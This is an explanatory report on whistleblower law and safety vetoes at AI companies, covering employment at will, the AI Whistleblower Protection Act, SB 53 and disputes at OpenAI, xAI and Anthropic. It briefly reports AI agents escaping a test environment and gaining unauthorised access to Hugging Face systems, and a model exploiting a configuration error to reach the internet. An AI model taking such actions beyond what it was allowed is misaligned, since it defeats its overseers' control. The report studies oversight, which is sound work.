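# Whistleblower protections and safety vetoes in AI companies: proposals, laws and precedents

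## What whistleblower protection and a safety veto are

Whistleblower protection is law that forbids employers from punishing workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger. A safety veto is a rule that lets a safety team or committee stop the release of a product. A company may adopt such a rule itself, or a legislature may impose it. Both ideas are older than artificial intelligence. They have entered the debate about AI because the people who build and test a new model often learn of its dangers before anyone else, and they work for a company that earns its money by releasing models.

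A whistleblower is a person who learns of wrongdoing or danger through work and reports it to someone able to act on it. An engineer who reports a danger to her manager is a whistleblower, as is one who reports it to a regulator. Retaliation is harm an employer does to a worker because of a report, usually dismissal but also demotion or loss of pay.

### Employment at will

The American rule of employment at will makes retaliation easy. If a worker has no written contract, the employer can generally fire them for "good cause, bad cause, or no cause at all", as Muhl (2001) put it in *The employment-at-will doctrine*, published in a US Labor Department journal. Every state except Montana follows the rule, and no other industrialised country applies it in the same way, according to *Filling in the Gap*, a Georgetown Law Journal note by Ali (2026). Workers can likewise quit without notice, and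 defenders of the rule consider this a fair and efficient bargain. Ali replies that the two rights are equal only in theory, since many workers live paycheck to paycheck.

Some courts make an exception when they find an implied promise of continued employment in a staff handbook or in years of service, and courts in a few states require employers to act in good faith. Ali considers both exceptions failures on the whole. The duty of good faith often helps only employees with many years of service, or those denied a benefit they reasonably expected, such as a sales bonus. Employers have learned to avoid making implied promises by printing prominent disclaimers in their handbooks. So if an AI company promises in a published policy not to punish staff who raise concerns, a worker cannot assume that a court would enforce the promise.

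The exception that courts use most forbids dismissals that offend "public policy". It dates from a 1959 California case in which a union had fired an employee for refusing to lie to a state legislative committee. Georgia does not recognise the exception, and many courts elsewhere read it narrowly. Ali describes a West Virginia cable technician, Todd Jarrell, who reported that colleagues were sabotaging communication lines to earn overtime on the repairs. The sabotage was a crime under state law, and Jarrell alleged that someone had died in a medical emergency while lines were down. The state's highest court still sided with the employer in 2023, reasoning that the criminal statute protected property and so expressed no substantial public policy.

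A worker who wants firmer protection than this needs a contract or a statute. Union contracts once protected many Americans from being fired unless the employer had just cause, but union membership is at a record low. Congress has passed whistleblower laws one industry at a time. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists laws for nuclear energy (1978), federal employees (1989), airlines (AIR21, 2000) and Wall Street (2010). The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would add one for AI.

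### Five questions about any whistleblower law

Whistleblower statutes vary widely, mainly in who they protect, what those people may report and to whom, what they must prove, and what they can recover. A report is a protected disclosure if the person making it, its subject and its recipient all meet the statute's conditions. Otherwise, the default rule of employment at will applies.

Whistleblower cases are often decided by whether the law covers the person who reported. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 is among the broadest in what it lets people report, but it covers only public employees. Whistleblower laws commonly leave out contractors, which matters here because AI companies hire them to run safety tests and to attack models in search of weaknesses. Luskin notes that the federal AI bill would cover contractors and former employees. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on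 the most powerful AI models, does not cover contractors. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct, but only a "covered employee" is protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

That distinction between illegality and danger is the heart of the question about what workers may report. Most state statutes protect a worker who reports illegal conduct, or conduct the worker reasonably believes to be illegal, and go no further. Ali gives two cases of what this leaves out. Catherine Coward, a psychiatric nurse in Georgia, told her supervisor that severe understaffing had made a patient's suicide attempt possible, and the hospital fired her. In Ohio, two dental workers warned their employer about a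 dentist who came to work hungover and had injured a patient under anaesthesia; one of them was fired, and the other alleged that she was too. All three lost their claims under their states' whistleblower statutes, because what they had reported was not a crime. (The Ohio pair could continue under the public-policy exception, which Coward, in Georgia, could not.)

A warning about an AI model will often resemble Coward's. Few laws limit how dangerous a model may be, so an employee who believes a model could help a novice make a biological weapon may be unable to name a rule the company is breaking. New York's statute avoids this problem by also protecting reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Maine's is broader and protects good-faith reports of any condition or practice that would put someone's health or safety at risk.

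Protection can also depend on who receives the report. Some state laws require the worker to tell a supervisor first, to give the company a chance to fix the problem, while others require a report to the government first. A worker without a lawyer can therefore lose protection by sending an accurate warning to the wrong recipient. Luskin describes the AI bill as generous on this point because it would accept reports to supervisors, company compliance programmes, Congress, the attorney general and most federal regulators.

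Federal regulations from OSHA (2020), the US workplace-safety agency, list the typical remedies for a worker who has faced retaliation. A court may order the employer to give back the job with its seniority, pay lost wages with interest, compensate for special damages, and cover legal costs. These remedies are meant to put the worker where she would have been without the retaliation. The AI bill would go further and double the lost wages.

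### Reasonable belief and the contributing-factor test

What the worker must prove has two parts, one about the warning and one about the punishment.

Whistleblower laws usually apply a standard of reasonable belief, which protects a reporter whose belief was reasonable on the facts known at the time, even if it proves wrong. Suppose a researcher at an AI company sees test results in which a model's safeguards fail against questions about biological weapons, and she reports a danger to the public. A month later, colleagues discover that the test was set up badly and that the safeguards work. Her report is still protected. If she had relied on a rumour when she could easily have checked the results, a court might well decide that it was not.

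Good faith is a looser standard because it requires only sincerity. LawAI points out that under SB 53 a covered employee may use a large developer's anonymous reporting channel on a good-faith belief, but can sue over retaliation only with "reasonable cause to believe". An employee could therefore use the channel as the law intends and still have no claim under it if the company identified and fired her.

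The employer's reason for acting is harder to prove. Companies seldom say they dismissed a worker for giving a warning, and under at-will employment they don't have to give a reason. Many federal statutes address this with the contributing-factor test. The worker must show that the report played some part in the punishment, and the employer must then justify the punishment.

Suppose the same researcher gets a strong review in March, sends her warning in April, and loses her job in June in what the company calls a reorganisation. To win under a statute that uses the test, she must first show that the warning more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The timing and the review help her, and an email in which her manager complains that she is holding up the launch would help more. She does not have to prove that the reorganisation was a sham. Once she has made her case, the company must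 show by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A list of posts to be cut that included hers and was drawn up in February, before her warning, might be enough. If the reorganisation was genuine but managers picked her partly because of the warning, the company loses unless it can prove, to the same standard, that they would have picked her without it.

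The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). Trevor Murray, a research strategist at UBS, told his supervisor that two leaders of a trading desk were pressing him to slant reports that he had to certify as his own independent views. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review, recommended removing him from his post, and UBS fired him. A jury found for Murray under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. An appeals court threw out the verdict because nobody had told the jury that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent", something close to ill will. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. Employment Law Worldview's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds SOX Whistleblowers Not Required to Show Retaliatory Intent* observes that it would not have mattered if UBS had moved against Murray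 because it believed he would be happier in a job without certification duties.

UBS had objected that such a rule would punish innocent employers for ordinary personnel decisions. The justices answered that an employer still wins if it would have done the same to an identical worker who had made no report, and that Congress had meant the test to favour workers. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024), a law firm's commentary, counts a dozen or so other federal whistleblower statutes with the same standard. The standard matters a lot when employer and worker give different accounts of a dismissal, as OpenAI and three safety researchers it fired did in October 2026.

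### From training to release

A safety veto applies to a company's decisions about an AI model, which can go through three stages. During training, computers adjust the large set of numbers that make up the model until it performs well, first on a mass of text and later on tasks that the company scores (reinforcement learning). The company's staff may then start using the model, for instance to write code. Companies call this stage "internal deployment". The last stage is public release, or "external deployment". A decision to allow either kind of deployment is a release decision.

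Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Before staff can use a model outside the research environment, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitoring would catch unsafe actions. Before public release, the company runs more tests and reviews the alerts from staff use, and outside parties test the most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation earlier, before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an independent organisation that tests AI models,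 describes other companies' policies that also call for testing during training and both before and after deployment.

A power to stop public release may come too late for some dangers. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access at a stage when no customer could use the model.

At each of these points, the safety team does much the same job: it measures what the model can do, judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and writes up its findings for whoever decides. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. How strict this rule is depends on the person who judges what is acceptable.

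### Veto, delay power and advisory power

A safety committee can have one of three degrees of power over that judgment. With advisory power, it can recommend against a release, but someone else decides. With delay power, it can hold up a release until stated conditions are met. With a veto, it can stop a release, and those who want the release cannot override the decision.

Suppose that a week before a company plans to release a model, its safety committee finds that one attempt in twenty gets past the filter that blocks questions about weapons. With advisory power, the committee can recommend waiting, but the chief executive can decide that the risk is tolerable and release the model on schedule. With delay power, the committee can hold the model back until a condition is met, for example until outside testers confirm that fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeds. The chief executive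 cannot skip that step, but once the testers confirm the result, the model is released even if the committee has since found another concern. With a veto, the committee can also block the release because of the new concern, until it changes its mind.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has only advisory power. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do, and the chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision. Leadership may also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster", in the framework's word. The company's board can reverse the decision, which gives the directors a power to block.

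Who appoints the committee matters as much as what its charter allows. OpenAI's leadership chooses the members of the advisory group for one-year terms. A chief executive who could replace a committee's members as soon as they refused a release could override its veto.

### How the two remedies fit together

Whistleblower protection helps a person who has been overruled, but it leaves the release decision in place. The court orders described above compensate the worker without withdrawing the model. A warning affects the model only if the person who receives it is able and willing to act. A veto lets a committee overrule the people who want to release a model before they do so, but it does not help an employee who thinks the committee has made a mistake.

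The two also depend on each other. If committee members are ordinary American employees, the company can fire them at will, so their veto is fragile unless a contract or statute protects them when they use it.

There are four positions on these remedies, and a person can hold more than one. Some people would protect anyone in a company who gives a serious warning of danger, even if no one has broken a law. Others would protect only reports from certain staff or about catastrophic risks, as SB 53 does for dangers that break no law. A third group wants companies to handle warnings through their own reporting channels, so that people who understand the model can judge them and trade secrets stay inside the company. Supporters of a veto would give safety staff the power to block a release themselves, because others can ignore a warning.

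## Disputes over safety warnings at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

The debate over these remedies draws on a few disputes, most of them at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The earliest was about a contract that OpenAI wanted departing employees to sign.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked for two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, mainly on forecasting. He resigned in April 2024, worried that the company was putting the race towards more capable models ahead of safety, and announced his departure on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers post. In May he added that refusing to sign the company's exit agreement had cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. The equity was vested, meaning he had already earned it. News outlets estimated its value at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study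 by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI.

On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox. They included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, in which a worker promises not to criticise the company. Anyone who signed also promised not to reveal that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, risked losing their vested equity. OpenAI appears to have used such terms since 2017, and more than 500 people may have signed. Outsiders had not heard about the agreement, apparently because everyone before Kokotajlo had signed it and so could not talk.

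OpenAI backed down within a day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it would not cancel any former employee's vested equity, and the company told former staff in writing that it had never done so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and released former employees from theirs, unless the clause also bound the company. How much Altman knew is still disputed. He apologised and said he had not known that the agreements let the company take back equity, but Vox reported that OpenAI's senior leaders, including Altman, had approved those provisions.

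OpenAI backed down because of press coverage rather than action by a court or regulator. No law stopped it or a competitor from drafting similar contracts later. Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined, so he could criticise OpenAI but not reveal its secrets.

Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, had put similar terms in its own severance agreements. One of its founders said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since June and would not enforce the old ones. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, checks whether companies state that such agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. According to AIWI, Anthropic scored ten out of ten on this point in the institute's January 2026 index, OpenAI and Google scored seven, and Meta and xAI scored zero because they had disclosed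 no such protection.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories warned of dangers ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction.

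Their complaint about the law was more specific. As Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount, the signatories objected that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because the risks in question were not yet illegal. The signatories therefore asked the companies themselves to commit to four principles:

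- to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks;
- to set up an anonymous process for raising concerns;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding, because a company would have to tolerate employees disclosing some of its secrets whenever they had good reason to think the proper channels had failed.

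OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and to its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline had existed for about two months and the committee for about a week. OpenAI could claim some progress on the first two principles because it had set up the hotline and already withdrawn the exit agreements, but its statement contained no promise on the fourth. Google did not answer press enquiries. Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer who helped organise the letter, said it was hard to tell from outside how seriously the company took its safety commitments, given the commercial pressure it was under.

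The letter had no legal force. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented the group without charge, compared a right to warn to fire alarms in schools. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed the letter. AIWI credits the episode with influencing both the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and California's SB 53. That is hard to verify, though the act was introduced less than a year later and would make restrictive agreements of this kind unenforceable. Signing did no visible harm to at least one signatory, Neel Nanda, who used his own name while working at Google DeepMind and still leads a research team there.

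### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 whistleblowers from OpenAI complained about the exit agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They alleged that the agreements broke federal whistleblower law by preventing employees from warning regulators about serious risks.

This claim was narrower than the one in the open letter and had a firmer legal basis, because an existing SEC rule forbids agreements that keep people from reporting to the agency. The contract itself can violate that rule, so the complainants did not need to show that a model was dangerous or that OpenAI had punished anyone.

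Five US senators wrote to Altman that month and asked him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any provision that could penalise employees for raising concerns. In August Senator Grassley asked for details of any SEC investigation and the number of employees who had sought permission to disclose information to federal authorities. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote separately to ask how the company protected whistleblowers and handled conflicts of interest, so they could judge whether the federal government needed to intervene.

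The SEC has not publicly announced any action on the complaint, but it normally keeps its investigations confidential, so the lack of an announcement doesn't reveal much about the complaint's merits. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The policy forbids retaliation and affirms that employees may report to agencies such as the SEC, but AIWI warns that the ban on retaliation may be voluntary rather than legally binding.

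### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI and xAI

When a company fires someone, outsiders often have only each side's account of why. This was the case when OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). He had also written a memo about the company's security, and he said OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #8*, a 2024 issue of his newsletter, that if this was true, it sounded like retaliation against a whistleblower, and that he had seen no denial.

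If OpenAI did tell Aschenbrenner that, the remark would be strong evidence under the contributing-factor test. It implies that OpenAI would not have fired him for the alleged leak alone, which the company would have to disprove. But the test applies only if a statute covers the report, and a memo about weak security at a private company may not describe anything illegal.

Devin Kim faces the same problem in his lawsuit against xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. He joined the company in 2024 and went on to lead work on its research tools. He alleges that he repeatedly warned xAI's leaders that Grok lacked adequate safeguards against discrimination, misinformation and weapons-related answers. xAI dismissed him in September 2025, by his account days before he was due to present his safety findings to those leaders. He sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California court on 9 June 2026,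 seeking compensation and punitive damages, according to Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw, in *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. He also alleges that he forfeited equity when he lost his job. These are one side's allegations, and xAI can still try to show that it had a legitimate reason for dismissing him, such as poor performance.

Lawyers and advocates disagree about how much California's general whistleblower statute would cover in a case like Kim's. Blumenthal Nordrehaug, a law firm that represents employees, reads it as protecting reports of threats to public health or safety as well as illegality. Sayidali and colleagues name only New York as a state that protects reports of more than illegal conduct. If they are right, Kim will have to connect each warning to a law he reasonably believed xAI was breaking. That may be easier for warnings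 about discrimination than for warnings about answers on weapons. SB 53 came too late to help him because the governor signed it in the month he lost his job, and it took effect the following January.

That January OpenAI fired a senior safety executive. She had objected in the preceding weeks to the launch of an "adult mode" and had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger federal protection, write that almost no one could prove that her dismissal was retaliation.

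The timing is suspicious but not conclusive, because a company that receives a credible complaint of discrimination has to deal with it even if the accused has just opposed a launch. The useful evidence would be the date of the complaint, how OpenAI investigated it, and how it had treated other executives in similar cases. Under a statute with the contributing-factor test, OpenAI would bear most of the burden of producing that evidence, but it is doubtful that any such statute covers her. SB 53 protects warnings of danger only when the harm could be catastrophic, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, and objections to an adult product would probably not meet that threshold.

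### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a test environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic made a similar disclosure about its models at about the same time. Both companies said they were pausing some tests while they added safeguards.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the Hugging Face incident contributed to the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI. On 8 September he wrote on X that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed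 with him, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

Neither company immediately answered AP's request for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Some sceptics suspect that AI companies talk up the dangers to make their products seem powerful, but Coxon insisted his warning was not a "marketing stunt".

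No one has alleged retaliation against Coxon. He left voluntarily, and Anthropic had promised two years earlier not to enforce its old non-disparagement terms. His warning concerned the priorities of two companies and the direction of the whole field, whereas Kim had identified gaps in one product.

### The dismissal of Balesni, Korbak and Wang

The best-documented dispute began with the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, both independent AI safety organisations, six days to examine its internal records, and METR published a report in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was the technical contact for the investigation, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on it. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can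 catch up.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published an article about a design in OpenAI's new Astra model that reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI began investigating the article as a possible leak, according to Free Press Journal, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. That month, its security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. They had set their chats with him to delete messages automatically, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

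OpenAI fired all three around the start of October. On 8 October they published a four-page letter denying that they had leaked the Astra story or done anything improper in their dealings with METR. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing TechCrunch, says they addressed the letter to three OpenAI bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group. They wrote that their abrupt dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to give outside evaluators less access, and they urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models.

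Each of them also gave a separate account on X:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of the way he had communicated with METR. The company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job", he said, in a post that Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quoted.
- Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property. He said he never had. The letter adds that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He called the stated reason a pretext and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns to the three of them in writing.
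- Wang wrote that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, which the department failed to do.

OpenAI announced on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and had mishandled information beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave NPR, a research leader wrote that the company did not fire people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but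 it has not publicly described any specific violation.

Both sides may be partly right. Wang admits that she still had access to the inbox, and the dispute is over whether that was misconduct or an administrative lapse. Korbak's job required him to talk to METR, but it may not have allowed him to share everything. Disappearing messages on Signal could hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy, and the contents of these chats may now be impossible to recover. The weakest part of OpenAI's case is its refusal to give details, because the three cannot rebut an unspecified accusation. The company may be withholding those details because describing a leak can reveal what leaked.

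The three would have a difficult case under existing law. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, said that California protects whistleblowers who report to the government or inside their company, but that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to a private safety organisation. He added that there probably shouldn't be one, and that he would not judge the dismissals until more was known (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). A claim based on their warnings inside OpenAI looks more promising, though a statute would still have to cover them. The Wall Street Journal reported that the three had campaigned internally to keep the workings of AI systems open to scrutiny.

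None of the three is known to have sued, and no court or regulator has published a finding on the dismissals. Two official inquiries into OpenAI were already under way, but neither is about the dismissals. California's attorney general had issued a subpoena over cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, had opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

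On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked for a promise that it would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They requested answers by 13 November.

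In Casar's letter, the lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face incident that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing needed to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. Constantin reports that OpenAI did not mention those warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

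### Which disputes a law against retaliation could reach

OpenAI's exit agreements silenced people by contract, and a law against retaliation is poorly suited to that. Kokotajlo risked his equity by refusing to promise silence, not by making a report, and he said he was "not sure what I'd want to say yet". He needed a rule that makes the contract unenforceable, like the one on which the SEC complaint was based.

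Aschenbrenner, Kim, the safety executive and the researchers Balesni, Korbak and Wang all lost their jobs for reasons they contest. Any of the six could lose a retaliation claim before a court considered the employer's motive. Aschenbrenner, Kim and the executive might fail because what they warned about was not illegal. A statute protecting warnings about substantial and specific dangers could remove that obstacle, at least for Kim's warnings about weapons. If the three researchers' case rested on what they told outsiders, the statute would also need to protect reports to outside evaluators.

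Because Coxon resigned to speak out, there was no dismissal for a court to reverse. Legal protection might have let him speak without resigning, but only if it covered public statements. Probably no official could have acted on a private report from him either, because he objected to a race between companies that no regulator had the power to stop.

The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring do not belong in any of these groups because, as far as is known, nobody silenced or fired them. The executives heard the warning and kept to the schedule. A law against retaliation would not have changed that, but a safety team with the power to delay the tests could have insisted on better monitoring first.

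## The case for protecting warnings of danger that break no law: US federal bills

Several people in these disputes had warned of something dangerous that no law clearly forbade. The main federal proposals are meant to protect such warnings. Their supporters argue that the gravest risks of AI are often not yet illegal, so a statute that protects only reports of lawbreaking does not cover the warnings that matter most.

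Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, lead the effort in Congress. In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a press release from Coons' office, Coons said he had long worried that tech companies know far more about the harms of their products than regulators or the public do. Grassley said too many people working in AI feel unable to speak up when they see something wrong. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, and 21 other organisations wrote in support of the senators' bill. They argued that insiders' past disclosures were often about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", as quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The Center also objects that AI safety staff, unlike nuclear and airline safety staff, have no whistleblower law of their own.

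Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, illustrate the gap with an invented case. A company's routine safety test shows that users could trick its new model into planning and carrying out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The company is under pressure to match its rivals, so it releases the model with safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and it misrepresents the test results in public. A prosecutor might find a charge that fits after a disaster, but until then it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken any law. An employee who took the results to a government agency in confidence might have no recourse if the company fired her. She would have even less to call illegal if the company had said nothing about its tests.

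Bullock and Arnold expect such cases because law tends to lag behind technology. When Napster, the music-sharing service, started in 1999, nobody could be sure whether it was legal, and courts were still settling the question for its successors in 2005. They also argue that the government has few other ways to learn what a model can do. Safety tests, outside audits and incident reports would all help, but in 2025 the United States mostly did not require them.

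### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a U.S. Senate bill, would protect reports of "AI violations" and "AI security vulnerabilities". An AI violation is either a breach of federal law in developing or using AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. An AI security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means, whether or not it breaks a law. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about security at OpenAI would probably have counted as a report of a vulnerability.

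The bill would cover many employers besides the leading AI companies. It would apply to anyone in commerce who pays a worker, and its definition of AI includes most machine learning, except common products with built-in AI, such as word processors. It could also protect a hospital employee who reported that managers were ignoring dangerous errors in a diagnostic system. As under most whistleblower laws, workers would only need to reasonably believe what they reported.

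The bill would protect reports to supervisors, government agencies, any colleague with authority to deal with the problem, and any individual member of Congress. It would also protect workers who testify or help in an official investigation. It does not mention journalists, the public or outside evaluators, so it would not have helped Tomek Korbak with anything he told METR.

The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" may cause trouble because a worker would have to address both the danger and the company's response to it, and nobody knows what response is appropriate. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues write in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (2026) that no other federal whistleblower law contains the phrase. An employer could point to any step it had taken, however cosmetic, and argue that the worker had no protection. Gitau and colleagues want Congress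 to delete the phrase and protect reports of the danger itself.

The reasonable-belief rule softens this problem, because the worker would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But it does little for a first warning. For example, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring. The executives may not have known of the problem before then, in which case there was no response to criticise. Once the executives had answered that the tests had to move fast, a second warning could have described an inadequate response. Under the bill's present wording, the second warning would be safer to give than the first, although companies and the public benefit when employees speak early.

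### How courts read "substantial and specific danger"

The drafters took the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues consider this a much lower standard than the one in California's SB 53, and write that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

This standard still excludes some warnings of danger. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the federal appeals court that hears most of these cases considered the dismissal of Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, who had told The Washington Post that staff shortages were making parks and parkways less safe. The court held that whether a danger qualifies depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it might come and how serious it would be. A danger that could cause harm only under speculative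 or improbable conditions does not qualify. Chambers won her job back in 2011, seven years after her dismissal.

For AI, this test favours warnings based on evidence about a particular system. Suppose a researcher's tests show that a model due for release next week gives a novice real help in making a pathogen. She can point to a harm that is severe, near and reasonably likely. A colleague who believes that the company's models will escape human control within ten years can point to a severe harm, but he would struggle to show that it is likely or near enough. Bullock and Arnold accept that the bill probably would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. Supporters base their case on the gravest risks of AI, but some of the gravest in the "Right to Warn" letter, such as a loss of control that ends in human extinction, may be too remote to meet this standard until someone can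 tie them to a test result or an incident.

### From complaint to court

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, under the procedures and burdens of proof in the aviation whistleblower law of 2000, including the contributing-factor test. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal district court and have a jury hear the case. The National Whistleblower Center, in *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, calls this route critical because administrative cases often drag on.

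The bill gives a worker six years from the retaliation to sue, or three years from when she learned or should have learned the relevant facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues take the later of the first two dates as the deadline, which must be right, since the ten-year limit would otherwise have no effect. But a worker must complain to the Labor Department before she can sue, and the aviation law gives her only 90 days to do so, so she could lose her claim if she relied on the six-year figure.

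A worker who wins would get her job back, double her lost pay, and the other usual remedies. The department or the court could order any other remedy it considered appropriate.

No contract could waive these rights. A company could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against an employee for making a protected report, and it could not use an arbitration clause to send her claim to a private arbitrator instead of the Labor Department or a court. Bullock and Arnold think OpenAI's exit agreements, which the company withdrew without any change in the law, show why Congress should put these limits in a statute.

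### Three gaps and the proposed repairs

Sayidali and colleagues support S. 1792 and call it the strongest proposal so far, but they find three gaps in the current federal bills.

The bills would help only after someone has spoken up. An employee deciding whether to report may not know that her confidentiality agreement would be unenforceable, or may fear a lawsuit she would eventually win. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in a March 2026 report that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they have no legal force. Sayidali and colleagues cite this finding and propose copying Rule 21F-17, the SEC rule behind the complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements. Under that rule, the agreement itself is the violation. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million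 penalty.

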